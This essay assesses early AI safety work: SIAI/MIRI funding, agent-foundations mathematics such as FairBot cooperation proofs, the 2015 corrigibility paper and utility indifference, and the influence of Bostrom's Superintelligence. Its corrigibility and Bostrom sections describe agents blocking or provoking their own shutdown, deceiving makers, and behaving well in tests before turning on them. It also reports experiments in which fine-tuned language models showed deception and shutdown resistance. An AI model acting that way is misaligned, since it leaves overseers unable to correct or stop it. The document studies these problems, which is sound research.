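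Yudkowsky has also written, without saying whose mistake it was, that it was "a huge, huge mistake" not to spend more on AGI alignment while it was "small and weird and unproven". By 2012, though, donors had already kept SIAI going through a theft, a failed programming language and years of poor management. The same managers might have used more money just as poorly.

Given the evidence available in 2012, the case against SIAI as an organisation was strong, and its leaders accepted much of it. Karnofsky relied only on public information, and he sent Muehlhauser a draft before publishing. Wei Dai's criticism of MIRI also supports Karnofsky's case. If the institute intended to build a superhuman AI with a small team, a cautious donor had good reason to hold back, even if the institute was right about the danger.

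Karnofsky's assumption that AI researchers had good reasons for ignoring the risk is harder to defend, because he hadn't found anyone who could state those reasons convincingly. There was already some evidence against it. The standard AI textbook discussed the risk for three and a half pages. In Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), a published exchange, Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, an AI researcher at Google, telling developers to listen to Yudkowsky. Shane Legg had called AGI his number one risk for the century. A few weeks of interviews with AI researchers in 2012 would have cost GiveWell very little. They might have shown Karnofsky that most researchers hadn't thought much about the risk, and might have saved several years.

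The expected good of a donation to SIAI in 2012 depends less on the size of the stakes than on whether SIAI's work would help or do harm. Karnofsky gave SIAI's theory less than a 10% chance of being relevant. For a problem this large, that is still enough to justify a grant, and it is far above the tiny probabilities in Pascal's Mugging. But he also thought that any effect SIAI had would probably make things worse.

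Suppose that a grant costs 1 unit of good and has a 10% chance of mattering, and that if it matters, it does either 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. If good and harm are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero. If the chance of good, given that the grant matters, is 60%, the expected benefit is 2 units, twice the cost. If it is 40%, the grant does 2 units of expected harm. Two reasonable people could easily have differed by that much in 2012, so one could have thought a grant to SIAI was well worth its cost while the other expected it to do harm.

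Mogensen's rule, which credits only choices that people would have made on the evidence they had, therefore gives different results for different donors. Tallinn had come to share SIAI's view of the problem through reading and conversation, and for him the grant was an obvious choice. Karnofsky was just as interested in doing good and had read much of the same material, but he would have refused. Still, in 2012 even he called reducing extinction risks a promising area for philanthropy, and a donor who agreed with him could have paid for FHI's three researchers.

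## MIRI's mathematical research, 2013–2015

The Singularity Institute had produced little technical research when Karnofsky criticised it in 2012. After it became MIRI, it focused mainly on mathematics, and it spent $3.3 million between 2013 and 2015. Critics' claim that hardly anything technical came of this money is mostly true of MIRI's methods, which play almost no part in how anyone makes AI systems today. MIRI had studied idealised machines that reason by proof, while companies went on to build AI out of neural networks. The claim is less fair to MIRI's concepts, some of which researchers still use to describe what could go wrong.

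### The aim of agent foundations

At the end of 2014 MIRI published an agenda for mathematical research on idealised reasoning agents, which it came to call *agent foundations*. MIRI wanted to clarify what it would take to achieve *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend.

Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI, writes in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that its researchers chose problems by imagining how they would design an aligned AI on a computer the size of Jupiter. They looked for steps they wouldn't know how to carry out even with that much computing power, because those steps were gaps in the theory. They seldom started from an imagined disaster and worked back to a cause, he writes.

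One gap was *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows. Until someone computes a distant digit of π, it makes sense to consider 5 and 3 equally likely. But the definition of π determines the digit, and standard probability theory gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to any statement that one could in principle prove or disprove. MIRI wanted rules for assigning sensible probabilities to such statements, because a real AI will have to act before it has worked out everything that follows from its knowledge.

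Another gap was *reflection*, or reasoning about one's own reasoning. An AI that rewrites its own program needs grounds for trusting the new version. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so an AI that relies on proof can't prove that a successor using the same axioms will reach only true conclusions.

MIRI used logic because it was the main tool mathematics had for handling claims like "this program outputs 7", though Soares didn't expect advanced AI to work by proving theorems. He accepted that real systems would rely on rules of thumb, but argued that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that fails even in theory.

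### Cooperation by proof

The neatest result of these years concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But if both players reason this way, they each get 1 point instead of 2.

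Unlike people, computer programs can read each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it cooperate, and no defector can exploit it. But if one programmer adds even a comment to the code, the two programs defect against each other. A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it does, but if the opponent does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

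*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by having the program search for a proof. Its program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so it can't be exploited.

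It is harder to see what two FairBots will do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems they might equally well both cooperate or both defect. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. Write □P for "P has a proof". For any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, Löb's theorem says:

If the system proves □P → P, then it also proves P.

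The formula □P → P means that if P has a proof, then P is true. Löb showed that a system can prove this formula only for statements it can already prove, though one might expect a trustworthy system to be able to prove it for every statement.

To apply the theorem, let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, B the statement that the second does, and P the statement that both do.

1. By definition, the second FairBot cooperates if A has a proof, and the first cooperates if B has one. In symbols, □A → B and □B → A.
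2. Suppose that P has a proof. A proof that both cooperate also yields a proof that each one does, so A and B both have proofs.
3. By step 1, both FairBots then cooperate, which makes P true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.

So there is a proof that both will cooperate. Each FairBot finds it and cooperates.

The outcome depends on which action needs a proof. If each program cooperated unless it could prove that the other would defect, both would defect, even though this rule looks more trusting than FairBot's. The proof uses the same four steps, with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

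Vladimir Slepnev discovered the FairBot result and wrote it up in an unpublished draft. Barasz and colleagues reproduced his proof with his permission and developed their own work at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. They showed that FairBots can cooperate even if different people wrote them in different programming languages, or if they use somewhat different axioms.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, so it gets 2 points when it could safely get 3. Barasz and colleagues compare this to a person with a cold who infects friends to repay the virus for not making the illness worse. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This extra check requires an additional axiom, that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. Without it, PrudentBot couldn't rule out that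 its opponent might find a false proof that the defector will cooperate.

No program is best against every opponent, because for any program someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. The setting is also artificial, since it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and even the finite versions of these programs might need impossibly long computations. Barasz and colleagues write that their theorems show that this approach to decision-making is possible, but not that it is practical.

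Later work has made the result more realistic but not practical. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch, who worked with MIRI, proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that can search only proofs of limited length. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version in 2019. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites the 2019 article and a paper on similar games by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives the FairBot result in an appendix.

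A small group of researchers still uses the result, mostly in game theory. It is much less relevant to safety. It shows how AI systems could cooperate with one another, but that doesn't make them cooperate with people and might help them act together against people. It also requires proofs about what a program will do, and nobody can prove much about what a large neural network will do.

### Corrigibility

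MIRI's work on shutting AI systems down was much closer to the practical problem. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. At a minimum, it must let them alter it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair its safety measures if they break, or at least report the fault. Any new systems it builds must also be corrigible.

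This is difficult for an agent that maximises a *utility function*, which is a rule that scores every outcome. The agent judges each plan by its current goals. If someone turns it off or changes those goals, it will usually achieve less by that standard, so it has a reason to stop them even without a survival instinct or ill will. Even if the agent understands that its makers meant to give it different goals, it still scores the change by the goals it has.

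Soares and colleagues reject two simple remedies. The first is to add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button, which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. An agent that would still gain from deception has a reason to search for forms of it that the penalties don't cover. The second is to make the agent uncertain about its goals, so that it learns them from people. If its makers tell it to find out what satisfies people and then provide it, they may expect to correct mistakes by showing displeasure. But the agent might learn that drugs produce the most satisfaction, and then resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

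"Corrigibility" studies a very simple case. The agent acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent then acts again. One utility function, N, rewards normal work, and another, S, rewards shutting down. The aim is to combine them so that the agent shuts down if the programmers press the button, but never tries to influence whether they press it.

Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. At a cost of 1 unit of work, the agent can either block the button or make it almost certain that someone will press it, perhaps by alarming people. The expected value of each choice depends on how much the agent gets for shutting down:

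| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Get someone to press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 20 |
| Always equal to the value of normal work | 10 | 9 | 9 |

If the agent values shutting down too little, it stops people from pressing its shutdown button. If it values shutting down too much, it tries to get itself shut down, which may be worse, because the surest way to make people press the button is to do something dangerous. The agent leaves the button alone only when it values shutting down and carrying on equally.

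Stuart Armstrong of FHI had devised a method of keeping the two equal, called *utility indifference*. In the version that Soares and colleagues use, the agent receives N if nobody presses the button and S + f(a) if somebody does. Here a is the agent's first action, and f is a correction term:

f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]

E stands for expected value. The first part of the correction adds the expected value of the normal work the agent loses by shutting down. The second part cancels the value the agent expects from S. If normal work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0, the correction is 10, so the agent expects 10 either way. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't sacrifice any normal work, however little, to change the chance that someone presses the button. The agent also shuts down if someone presses the button, because the correction is fixed by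 then and only S affects what the agent does next.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains the idea with a casino game. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets. The casino promises to top up the blue box until it matches the red one, so the player should put all the money in the red box and ignore the blue one. In the same way, an agent with the correction term plans as if nobody will ever press the button.

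As a result, the agent has no incentive to make sure shutdown works, which is the first failure Soares and colleagues found in the method. Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery. A version that ignores the shutdown button is worth 10 as normal work, and a version that obeys it is worth 9.9 because it takes slightly longer to write. If someone presses the button and the machinery doesn't stop, S gives a score of −1,000. The correction for the unsafe version is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, which brings the total back up to 10. The agent chooses the unsafe software to gain 0.1, and would do so however bad the accident was.

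The second failure is that the agent would take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever it lost. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value of normal work, given that the button is not pressed, is 10. The correction term also gives the agent 10 when the arm presses the button. Building the arm is therefore worth 10 to the agent and watching is worth 5, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

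They also found S hard to specify. An AI that is halfway through constructing a building may endanger people if it stops all its machinery at once, but if it has to clear the site first, parts of it must keep running for days. They concluded that the problem was wide open, and that solving it might mean giving up the idea of a utility-maximising agent.

Armstrong and Laurent Orseau extended the indifference method in 2016 to agents that act many times in a row. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it ever escapes human control it will turn itself off and do no harm. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein argues that this problem is less serious than it sounds. Nobody has a method that meets every condition in the 2015 paper, so that paper's most lasting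 contribution is a clear statement of the problem.

### From early concepts to recent experiments

The worry about shutdown predated MIRI's paper. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would develop the same basic "drives", because these would help them achieve it. In Burden et al.'s list, the systems would protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged, improve themselves, acquire resources and behave rationally. Bostrom developed this into the idea of *instrumental convergence*. He also proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, to counter the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be good. Yudkowsky had already proposed coherent extrapolated volition as an answer to which goals such a machine should have.

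Of these ideas, Omohundro's has the closest counterpart in recent experiments. In its review of technical AI safety in 2025, Arb Research describes a series of studies in which researchers trained language models on one narrow kind of antisocial task. The models then misbehaved in ways that nobody had trained or rewarded, including deception, harmful advice, extremist sympathies and "shutdown resistance". By 2025, researchers were observing a behaviour in real systems that MIRI had been able to study only in a toy model.

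These experiments don't show that Omohundro was right about the cause. He thought an AI would resist shutdown because it couldn't achieve its goals once it was off. If that were the whole explanation, we wouldn't expect the resistance to appear alongside extremist sympathies, which don't help with most goals. It seems more likely that the training made the models behave worse in general. Arb also describes research on whether models pick up behaviour from stories about AI in their training data, and those stories include many machines that refuse to be switched off. A better test of Omohundro's argument would be whether models resist shutdown more when it would stop them finishing a task.

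The orthogonality thesis is harder to test because it is about which minds are possible. The fine-tuning studies are at least consistent with it, since a little extra training gave capable models worse aims. Coherent extrapolated volition hasn't led to experiments of this kind, and it is hard to see how it could, because nobody can measure what humanity would want if it knew more. AI companies have taken the more modest approach of writing down the values and rules they want a model to follow and training it on them.

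### Open Philanthropy's review

The most thorough outside assessment of agent foundations came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI. It asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous eighteen months. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student took part in the assessment. Daniel Dewey, who had moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

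Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains most of the reviews of three papers. The best-reviewed paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, describes a working system in which a proof checker can reason about its own proofs to any chosen depth. An outside reviewer thought only about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But when the internal reviewers were asked how promising it was compared with other AI safety work, one answered "Fairly typical" and the other "Less promising than usual". Both doubted that practical AI would ever reason by proof in a way that made the problem matter.

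Another paper gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. An outside reviewer noted that the method would take impossibly long to run and called the paper's authors "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities". The internal reviewer rated it between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual". The remaining paper was about making predictions when the answers arrive very late. One outside reviewer found errors in its proofs, though they were probably fixable. Another thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two.

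Open Philanthropy compared the work it had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. At its 2015 rate of spending, MIRI would have spent about $2.5 million in eighteen months, or between $800,000 and $2.5 million for each year of student-level work. The research doesn't seem cheap, even though these figures overstate its price because the five results weren't everything MIRI did and the budget also paid for administration and fundraising.

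The advisers also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Deep learning now looks likely to do so. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

The review is seriously limited as evidence about 2013 to 2015 because it covered neither FairBot nor corrigibility. Open Philanthropy asked for recent results, preferably by newer staff, partly because some of MIRI's older work might have involved Christiano, who was by then an adviser to Open Philanthropy. Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether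 or not it had made real progress. That may have been true, but outsiders could hardly check it.

In his reply, Soares agreed with many of the criticisms. He wrote that neither of the two papers on prediction and probability was compelling alone. They mattered to MIRI because their methods proved hard to combine, and trying to combine them led later in 2016 to a more general result called logical induction. He wasn't troubled by the impossibly long running times, since the best earlier theories of ideal reasoning described methods that no computer could run at all.

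Soares traced most of the disagreement to two questions. He thought it would be very hard to align an AI smarter than people without understanding in principle how it reasons, and he thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of advanced AI came first. Deep learning came first, and MIRI's work did nothing to prevent it, which counts against his second view. The first question is still open, because nobody has had to align a system far more intelligent than people. If Soares was right about it, the failure of agent foundations was a much greater loss than the reviewers believed.

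### Lasting concepts, abandoned methods

In 2020 MIRI reported that a research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed, and by 2024 it was putting more effort into persuading governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. The 2020 admission was about later work, but it gives little reason to think that the earlier mathematics had come close to a solution.

Slepnev's opinion deserves considerable weight because he found the central result and still enjoys the subject. In 2026 he wrote that agent foundations had little connection to the alignment of AI systems now in development. He considered it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and left it to others to decide whether it deserved money or prestige.

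Richard Ngo disagrees. He considers agent foundations the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific understanding, whereas most of the field tries to improve existing systems bit by bit. He thinks the FairBot result contains a deep insight, but that nobody has yet built on it in a way that makes its depth obvious. He also mentions a 2013 paper by Christiano and others on how a formal theory can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. A logic professor told him it belonged in every logic textbook.

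A reader objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, and that any such theory would need wildly unrealistic assumptions. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, or about life before Darwin. It is hard to tell whether a subject is messy or only looks that way because nobody understands it yet, which is a good reason not to dismiss the research. But these examples are weak evidence that it will succeed, because Newton and Darwin are famous for having found simple theories, and we seldom hear about the people who looked for one and failed. Ngo now works on agent foundations and admits that this could make him look biased, although he was fairly dismissive of it during his first five years in the field.

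Dewey and Ngo also disagree about who should judge such work. In 2017 Dewey argued that agent foundations had won little support among AI researchers and so wouldn't attract many people to the field, and he thought MIRI was about the right size. Ngo replies that this meant deferring to people who didn't yet take AGI seriously. He is right that these researchers' indifference was poor evidence about the danger. But it was better evidence about the mathematics, which several of the reviewers were well qualified to assess. MIRI's foresight about the danger also didn't show that it had chosen the right way to address that danger.

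MIRI's research fits Ord's warning that early work may prepare for the wrong version of a threat. The correction term assumes an agent with an explicit utility function, and the proof searches assume a program whose behaviour one can prove things about, but a large language model is neither. The definition of corrigibility makes no such assumption. People can ask whether a neural network deceives its makers or resists shutdown without knowing how it works inside, and a company can train a model to accept correction without using any of MIRI's mathematics.

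The concepts also took far less work to produce than the methods. Omohundro's came from a single conference paper. The definition of corrigibility takes up a few paragraphs of a ten-page paper and didn't require proving any theorems. But concepts that take little work may also be easy to replace. Wiener had raised the worry about shutdown in 1960, and someone would surely have named the problem once language models began to resist shutdown. MIRI's paper gave researchers about a ten-year head start on the problem. The value of that head start depends on what they did with it, and they still don't have a solution.

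## Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence and public concern

While MIRI was writing for mathematicians, Bostrom, a philosopher at a small Oxford institute, presented many of the same worries to the public. *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014 and became a bestseller, and within months some of the most famous people in science and technology were warning about AI. Bostrom seems to have influenced a few powerful people, but there is little sign that he changed public opinion.

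### A chapter that outgrew its book

FHI owed its existence to James Martin, a futurist who had made his fortune in IT, and to some luck. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, Ough (2025) describes how Bostrom, then a young philosopher at Oxford, heard from a colleague that Martin wanted to fund research on the future there. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, the largest gift it had received. A small part of the money paid for a few people at FHI for three years.

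Martin did not fund Bostrom to write a book about AI. In 2009, Bostrom began a book about existential risks in general, with chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology. The AI chapter kept growing until he pasted it into a new file, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of him (Khatchadourian, 2015).

Bostrom shared drafts of the book with other people for years. Sandberg writes that FHI circulated an early version at its first conference on AI, in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis spoke. A study group at FHI discussed the work in progress, which led its members to write their own papers. MacAskill attended seminars on the book in 2012 and 2013.

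Many of the ideas they discussed came from SIAI. Yudkowsky and Bostrom often corresponded, and both had belonged to the Extropians, an online group who hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. FHI had also helped start Overcoming Bias, the first home of the Sequences. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) discusses Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition at length and has a section on tool AIs, the subject of Karnofsky's argument with SIAI. In it, Bostrom thanks Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano for discussions, and Luke Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman for especially detailed comments. He also wrote a 2013 article with Muehlhauser, "Why we need Friendly AI", and two papers with Shulman (*Nick Bostrom—CV*).

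Bostrom did more than publicise SIAI's ideas. He had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s and introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002. Khatchadourian thinks Bostrom's contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the edge of academia. SIAI had needed someone to do this, because it had held many of the same ideas for a decade without persuading many academics.

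*Superintelligence* cost very little to produce. If we count five years of Bostrom's time, plus all the time FHI's first two technical safety researchers worked there before the book was published, the total is about £770,000, or $1.2 million, at FHI's usual cost of £77,000 a year per researcher. Bostrom presumably cost more than an ordinary researcher, but the estimate also includes time that all three spent on other work.

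A much harsher estimate would include all of the £2.5 million that FHI received from the Oxford Martin School between 2006 and 2014, and the $3.6 million that SIAI spent from 2010 to 2013. That comes to about $7.6 million, or 1.4% of what the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025.

### The argument

Bostrom writes that people dominate the planet because of a modest advantage in general intelligence, and that the fate of gorillas now depends more on us than on the gorillas themselves. Our fate could likewise depend on machines more intelligent than we are. He doesn't claim to know when anyone will build them, but he thinks it somewhat likely this century. An intelligence explosion might take a machine from roughly human ability to far beyond it before people had time to react. Its intelligence wouldn't make its goals humane, and instrumental convergence would lead it to resist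 being switched off. It might therefore behave well while it was weak and turn on its makers only once they could no longer stop it, so good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of safety. Before building a superintelligence, people would have to work out how to control what it does, which Bostrom calls the "control problem", and they would probably get only one chance.

Bostrom illustrates this with a fable about sparrows who want an owl to help them build nests. One suggests learning to tame owls first, but the others reply that finding an owl's egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look for one. The few who stay behind find it very difficult to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on. MIRI's researchers had much the same problem, because they were trying to work out how to control superintelligent AI before any existed.

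The book is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Bostrom writes in the preface that many of his points are probably wrong, but he thought the alternatives in the literature were worse, including the common view that people could reasonably ignore superintelligence for now.

### Reception in 2014 and 2015

In August 2014 the book reached the top 25 nonfiction e-books on the New York Times bestseller list, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Superintelligence on NYT bestseller list* (2014). Oxford University Press' *Annual Report of the Delegates of the University Press 2014/15* (2015) puts it first among the year's successes in academic and professional publishing and credits it with inspiring international debate. But its place on the bestseller list doesn't show how many people finished it, and the Sunday Telegraph called it "a damn hard read".

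NHBS, an online bookseller, includes that line in its collection of press quotations about the book. Most of the others are more flattering, as one would expect from a company selling the book. The Economist called the book valuable, and the Financial Times said the problem deserved the attention of the next generation's best mathematicians.

Reviews by specialists are more informative. In a 2015 journal review, Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, called Bostrom's book "by far the best work on these issues to date". He found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier work, which was mostly conference papers, edited volumes and journalism. Goertzel (2015) was less favorable in *Superintelligence*, a long critique that shares the book's title. As SIAI's former director of research, he knew the arguments well, and he was still trying to build AGI. He took Bostrom to be calling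 for heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps with only a few government-approved researchers allowed to work on it.

Many AI researchers dismissed the whole subject. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Another leading researcher compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni admitted to Khatchadourian that the field would one day have to face Bostrom's questions, and said that much of the disagreement was about timing. He said nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I. in the next five to ten years". ChatGPT appeared seven years later, so the objection about timing, which was the most common one to the book, held up worst, although that doesn't show that Bostrom was right about what a superintelligence would do.

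Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking made the most famous statements of concern, which accounts of the period often treat as responses to the book. Musk responded most directly, recommending *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and writing that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". But he was worried about AI before the book was published. He had invested in DeepMind after Hassabis alarmed him, and Bostrom thanks him in the acknowledgements for discussions that preceded the book. The book gave Musk a respectable source to cite, which may have mattered when he gave $10 million for safety research the following January.

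Gates is a better example of an outsider whom the book may have influenced. Bostrom doesn't thank him in the acknowledgements, so Gates probably played no part in writing it. In January 2015 Gates said on Reddit that he agreed with Musk and couldn't understand why some people weren't concerned. He didn't name the book then, but he recommended it in China that March.

Hawking's first warning appeared in May 2014, two months before the book was published, so it can't have been a response to the published book. It was an article for The Independent, written with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They began with the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, and complained that hardly anyone outside a few small institutes, including FHI and MIRI, was doing serious research on the dangers. That December, in reply to a question about his new speech software,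 Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Khatchadourian says only that Hawking "echoed" the book's warning.

Hawking, however, was connected to Bostrom's circle through Russell and Tegmark, who had both discussed the subject with Bostrom before *Superintelligence* appeared. Tegmark was also helping to start the Future of Life Institute. Hawking's warnings are therefore evidence of the early movement's influence, but not of the book's.

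### MacAskill's testimony

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, MacAskill said he had found the seminars frustrating because the subject seemed "pie-in-the-sky" and he didn't expect the book to have much impact. "I've really been proved wrong there," he said. He called it "enormously influential" in the conversation about AI, and thought most people don't realise where its ideas came from.

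MacAskill's account deserves some weight because he watched the work being done and is admitting that his own forecast failed. He was also the leading sceptic of claims that the present is an unusually influential time, so he was unlikely to exaggerate what a few philosophers in Oxford could achieve.

But by 2025 he had reasons to think well of the book. He helped found effective altruism, which shared people, ideas and for many years an office with FHI. He mentioned the seminars while explaining why he had moved to AGI preparedness, a new field where he hopes early conceptual work will be just as influential. If *Superintelligence* had achieved little, his own choice of work would look worse. He also offered no measurements, and he described the book's effect on what people talk about, which may be much larger than its effect on what they do.

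He changed his mind about the present, telling 80,000 Hours that the next five to ten years may be special because investment in AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy into a large one, which can happen only once. That is a reason to think 2025 was an important time, but it is little evidence about whether a pound spent in Oxford in 2012 did unusual good.

MacAskill's testimony counts against the idea that funding this work was an obvious bargain at the time, because a donor in 2012 could hardly have counted on a bestseller. MacAskill was a well-informed altruist who heard the arguments in person, and even he expected little from the book. Bostrom wasn't confident either, writing in the preface that he had an earlier version of himself in mind as the reader, which "could prove a narrow demographic".

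The book cost so little, however, that a donor didn't need to be confident it would succeed. Suppose someone in 2012 thought a project like this had a 5% chance of becoming as influential as *Superintelligence* did. At £770,000 per attempt, each success would cost about £15 million ($25 million) on average. That is twenty times what the book cost, but less than 5% of what the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025.

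### Press coverage and polls

If *Superintelligence* changed what the public thought, concern should have risen soon after it was published in 2014. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who studied thirty years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, found in 2017 that discussion had increased sharply since 2009, five years before the book, and had always been more optimistic than pessimistic. Worries about losing control of AI grew in the last few years of their data, as one would expect if the book had an effect. But worries about ethics and jobs grew too, and the book is much less likely to have caused those.

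Polling suggests the book had even less influence. In 2015 Monmouth University found that 44% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, the figure was 55%. The Pew Research Center asked a milder question, about the growing use of AI in daily life, and found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited in 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023.

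Pew's measure of concern about AI barely changed in the year before ChatGPT caught on, then rose by 14 percentage points in eight months. Monmouth's 2015 figure of 44% is harder to interpret because there is no matching figure from before *Superintelligence* was published. Even a million American readers would have been only about 0.4% of the country's adults, so most of the 44% can't have got their worries from reading the book. Some may have got them from headlines about Musk and Hawking.

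Films are a more obvious source of public concern. *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) introduced far more people to the idea of machines turning on their makers than any philosopher did. They probably explain why so many people already had an answer when Monmouth University polled them.

Films about dangerous AI had been around for decades, so they don't explain why scientists and billionaires started to worry in 2014. If anything, films made the subject harder to take seriously. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that academics had avoided it because they didn't want to be mistaken for cranks. The films also left out much of what worried Bostrom. The AI he described could kill people as a side effect of pursuing some harmless-sounding goal, without hating anyone or rebelling, and nobody would be able to stop it at the last minute.

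Progress in AI is a stronger rival explanation for the change among experts. In 2009 Horvitz, then president of the main professional association for AI researchers, brought colleagues together at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term risks. Bart Selman, who helped organise the meeting, recalled the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". By 2015 many more researchers were willing to consider the question. Both *Superintelligence* and deep learning had appeared in the meantime. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, predicted that machines would need at least twenty more years to describe the contents of a picture. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Researchers who saw this had good reason to reconsider the long-term risks even if they hadn't read *Superintelligence*.

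Other books help to separate the two explanations. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* made a similar case in 2013, and Stuart Armstrong of FHI published the short *Smarter Than Us* in 2014. Both appeared during the same burst of progress in AI, but neither had nearly as much effect on scientists or donors. That effect seems to have required an Oxford professor, a university press, several hundred pages of careful argument and the luck of Musk's endorsement.

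The next widely read book of this kind was probably Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in 2017, followed by Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019. If either could have had the same effect, Bostrom's book brought elite concern forward by three to five years. In those years Musk made his gift, Sam Altman read Bostrom's book and helped found OpenAI, and Karnofsky stopped assuming that AI experts had good reasons not to worry. A delay of a few years could therefore have had large effects, good or bad.

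### FHI after the book

Success brought FHI more money and people. Sandberg reports that it grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2017 it started a programme on AI governance, which became its largest team. The programme left the university in 2021 to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's restrictions and is now the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

The faculty stopped FHI from hiring and fundraising in 2020. Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy and says that getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails after the funder and the university had both approved it. He also admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics.

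Others put more of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former manager, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In a 2021 resignation letter that Ough has read, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt complained that Bostrom put his own research ahead of the institute's relations with Oxford. In January 2023, Bostrom learned that a critic was likely to release a racist email he had written in 1996. He published it himself with an apology, and his reputation suffered further.

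Bostrom's habits hurt FHI but may also have helped him write *Superintelligence*. He worked at night, avoided meetings and shielded his staff from most academic duties. This worked much better for spending five years on a book about a subject no department wanted than for running a 40-person institute. By the time FHI closed, its influence no longer depended on its survival, because its former staff worked elsewhere and anyone could read the book.

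### The warnings of 2025 and 2026

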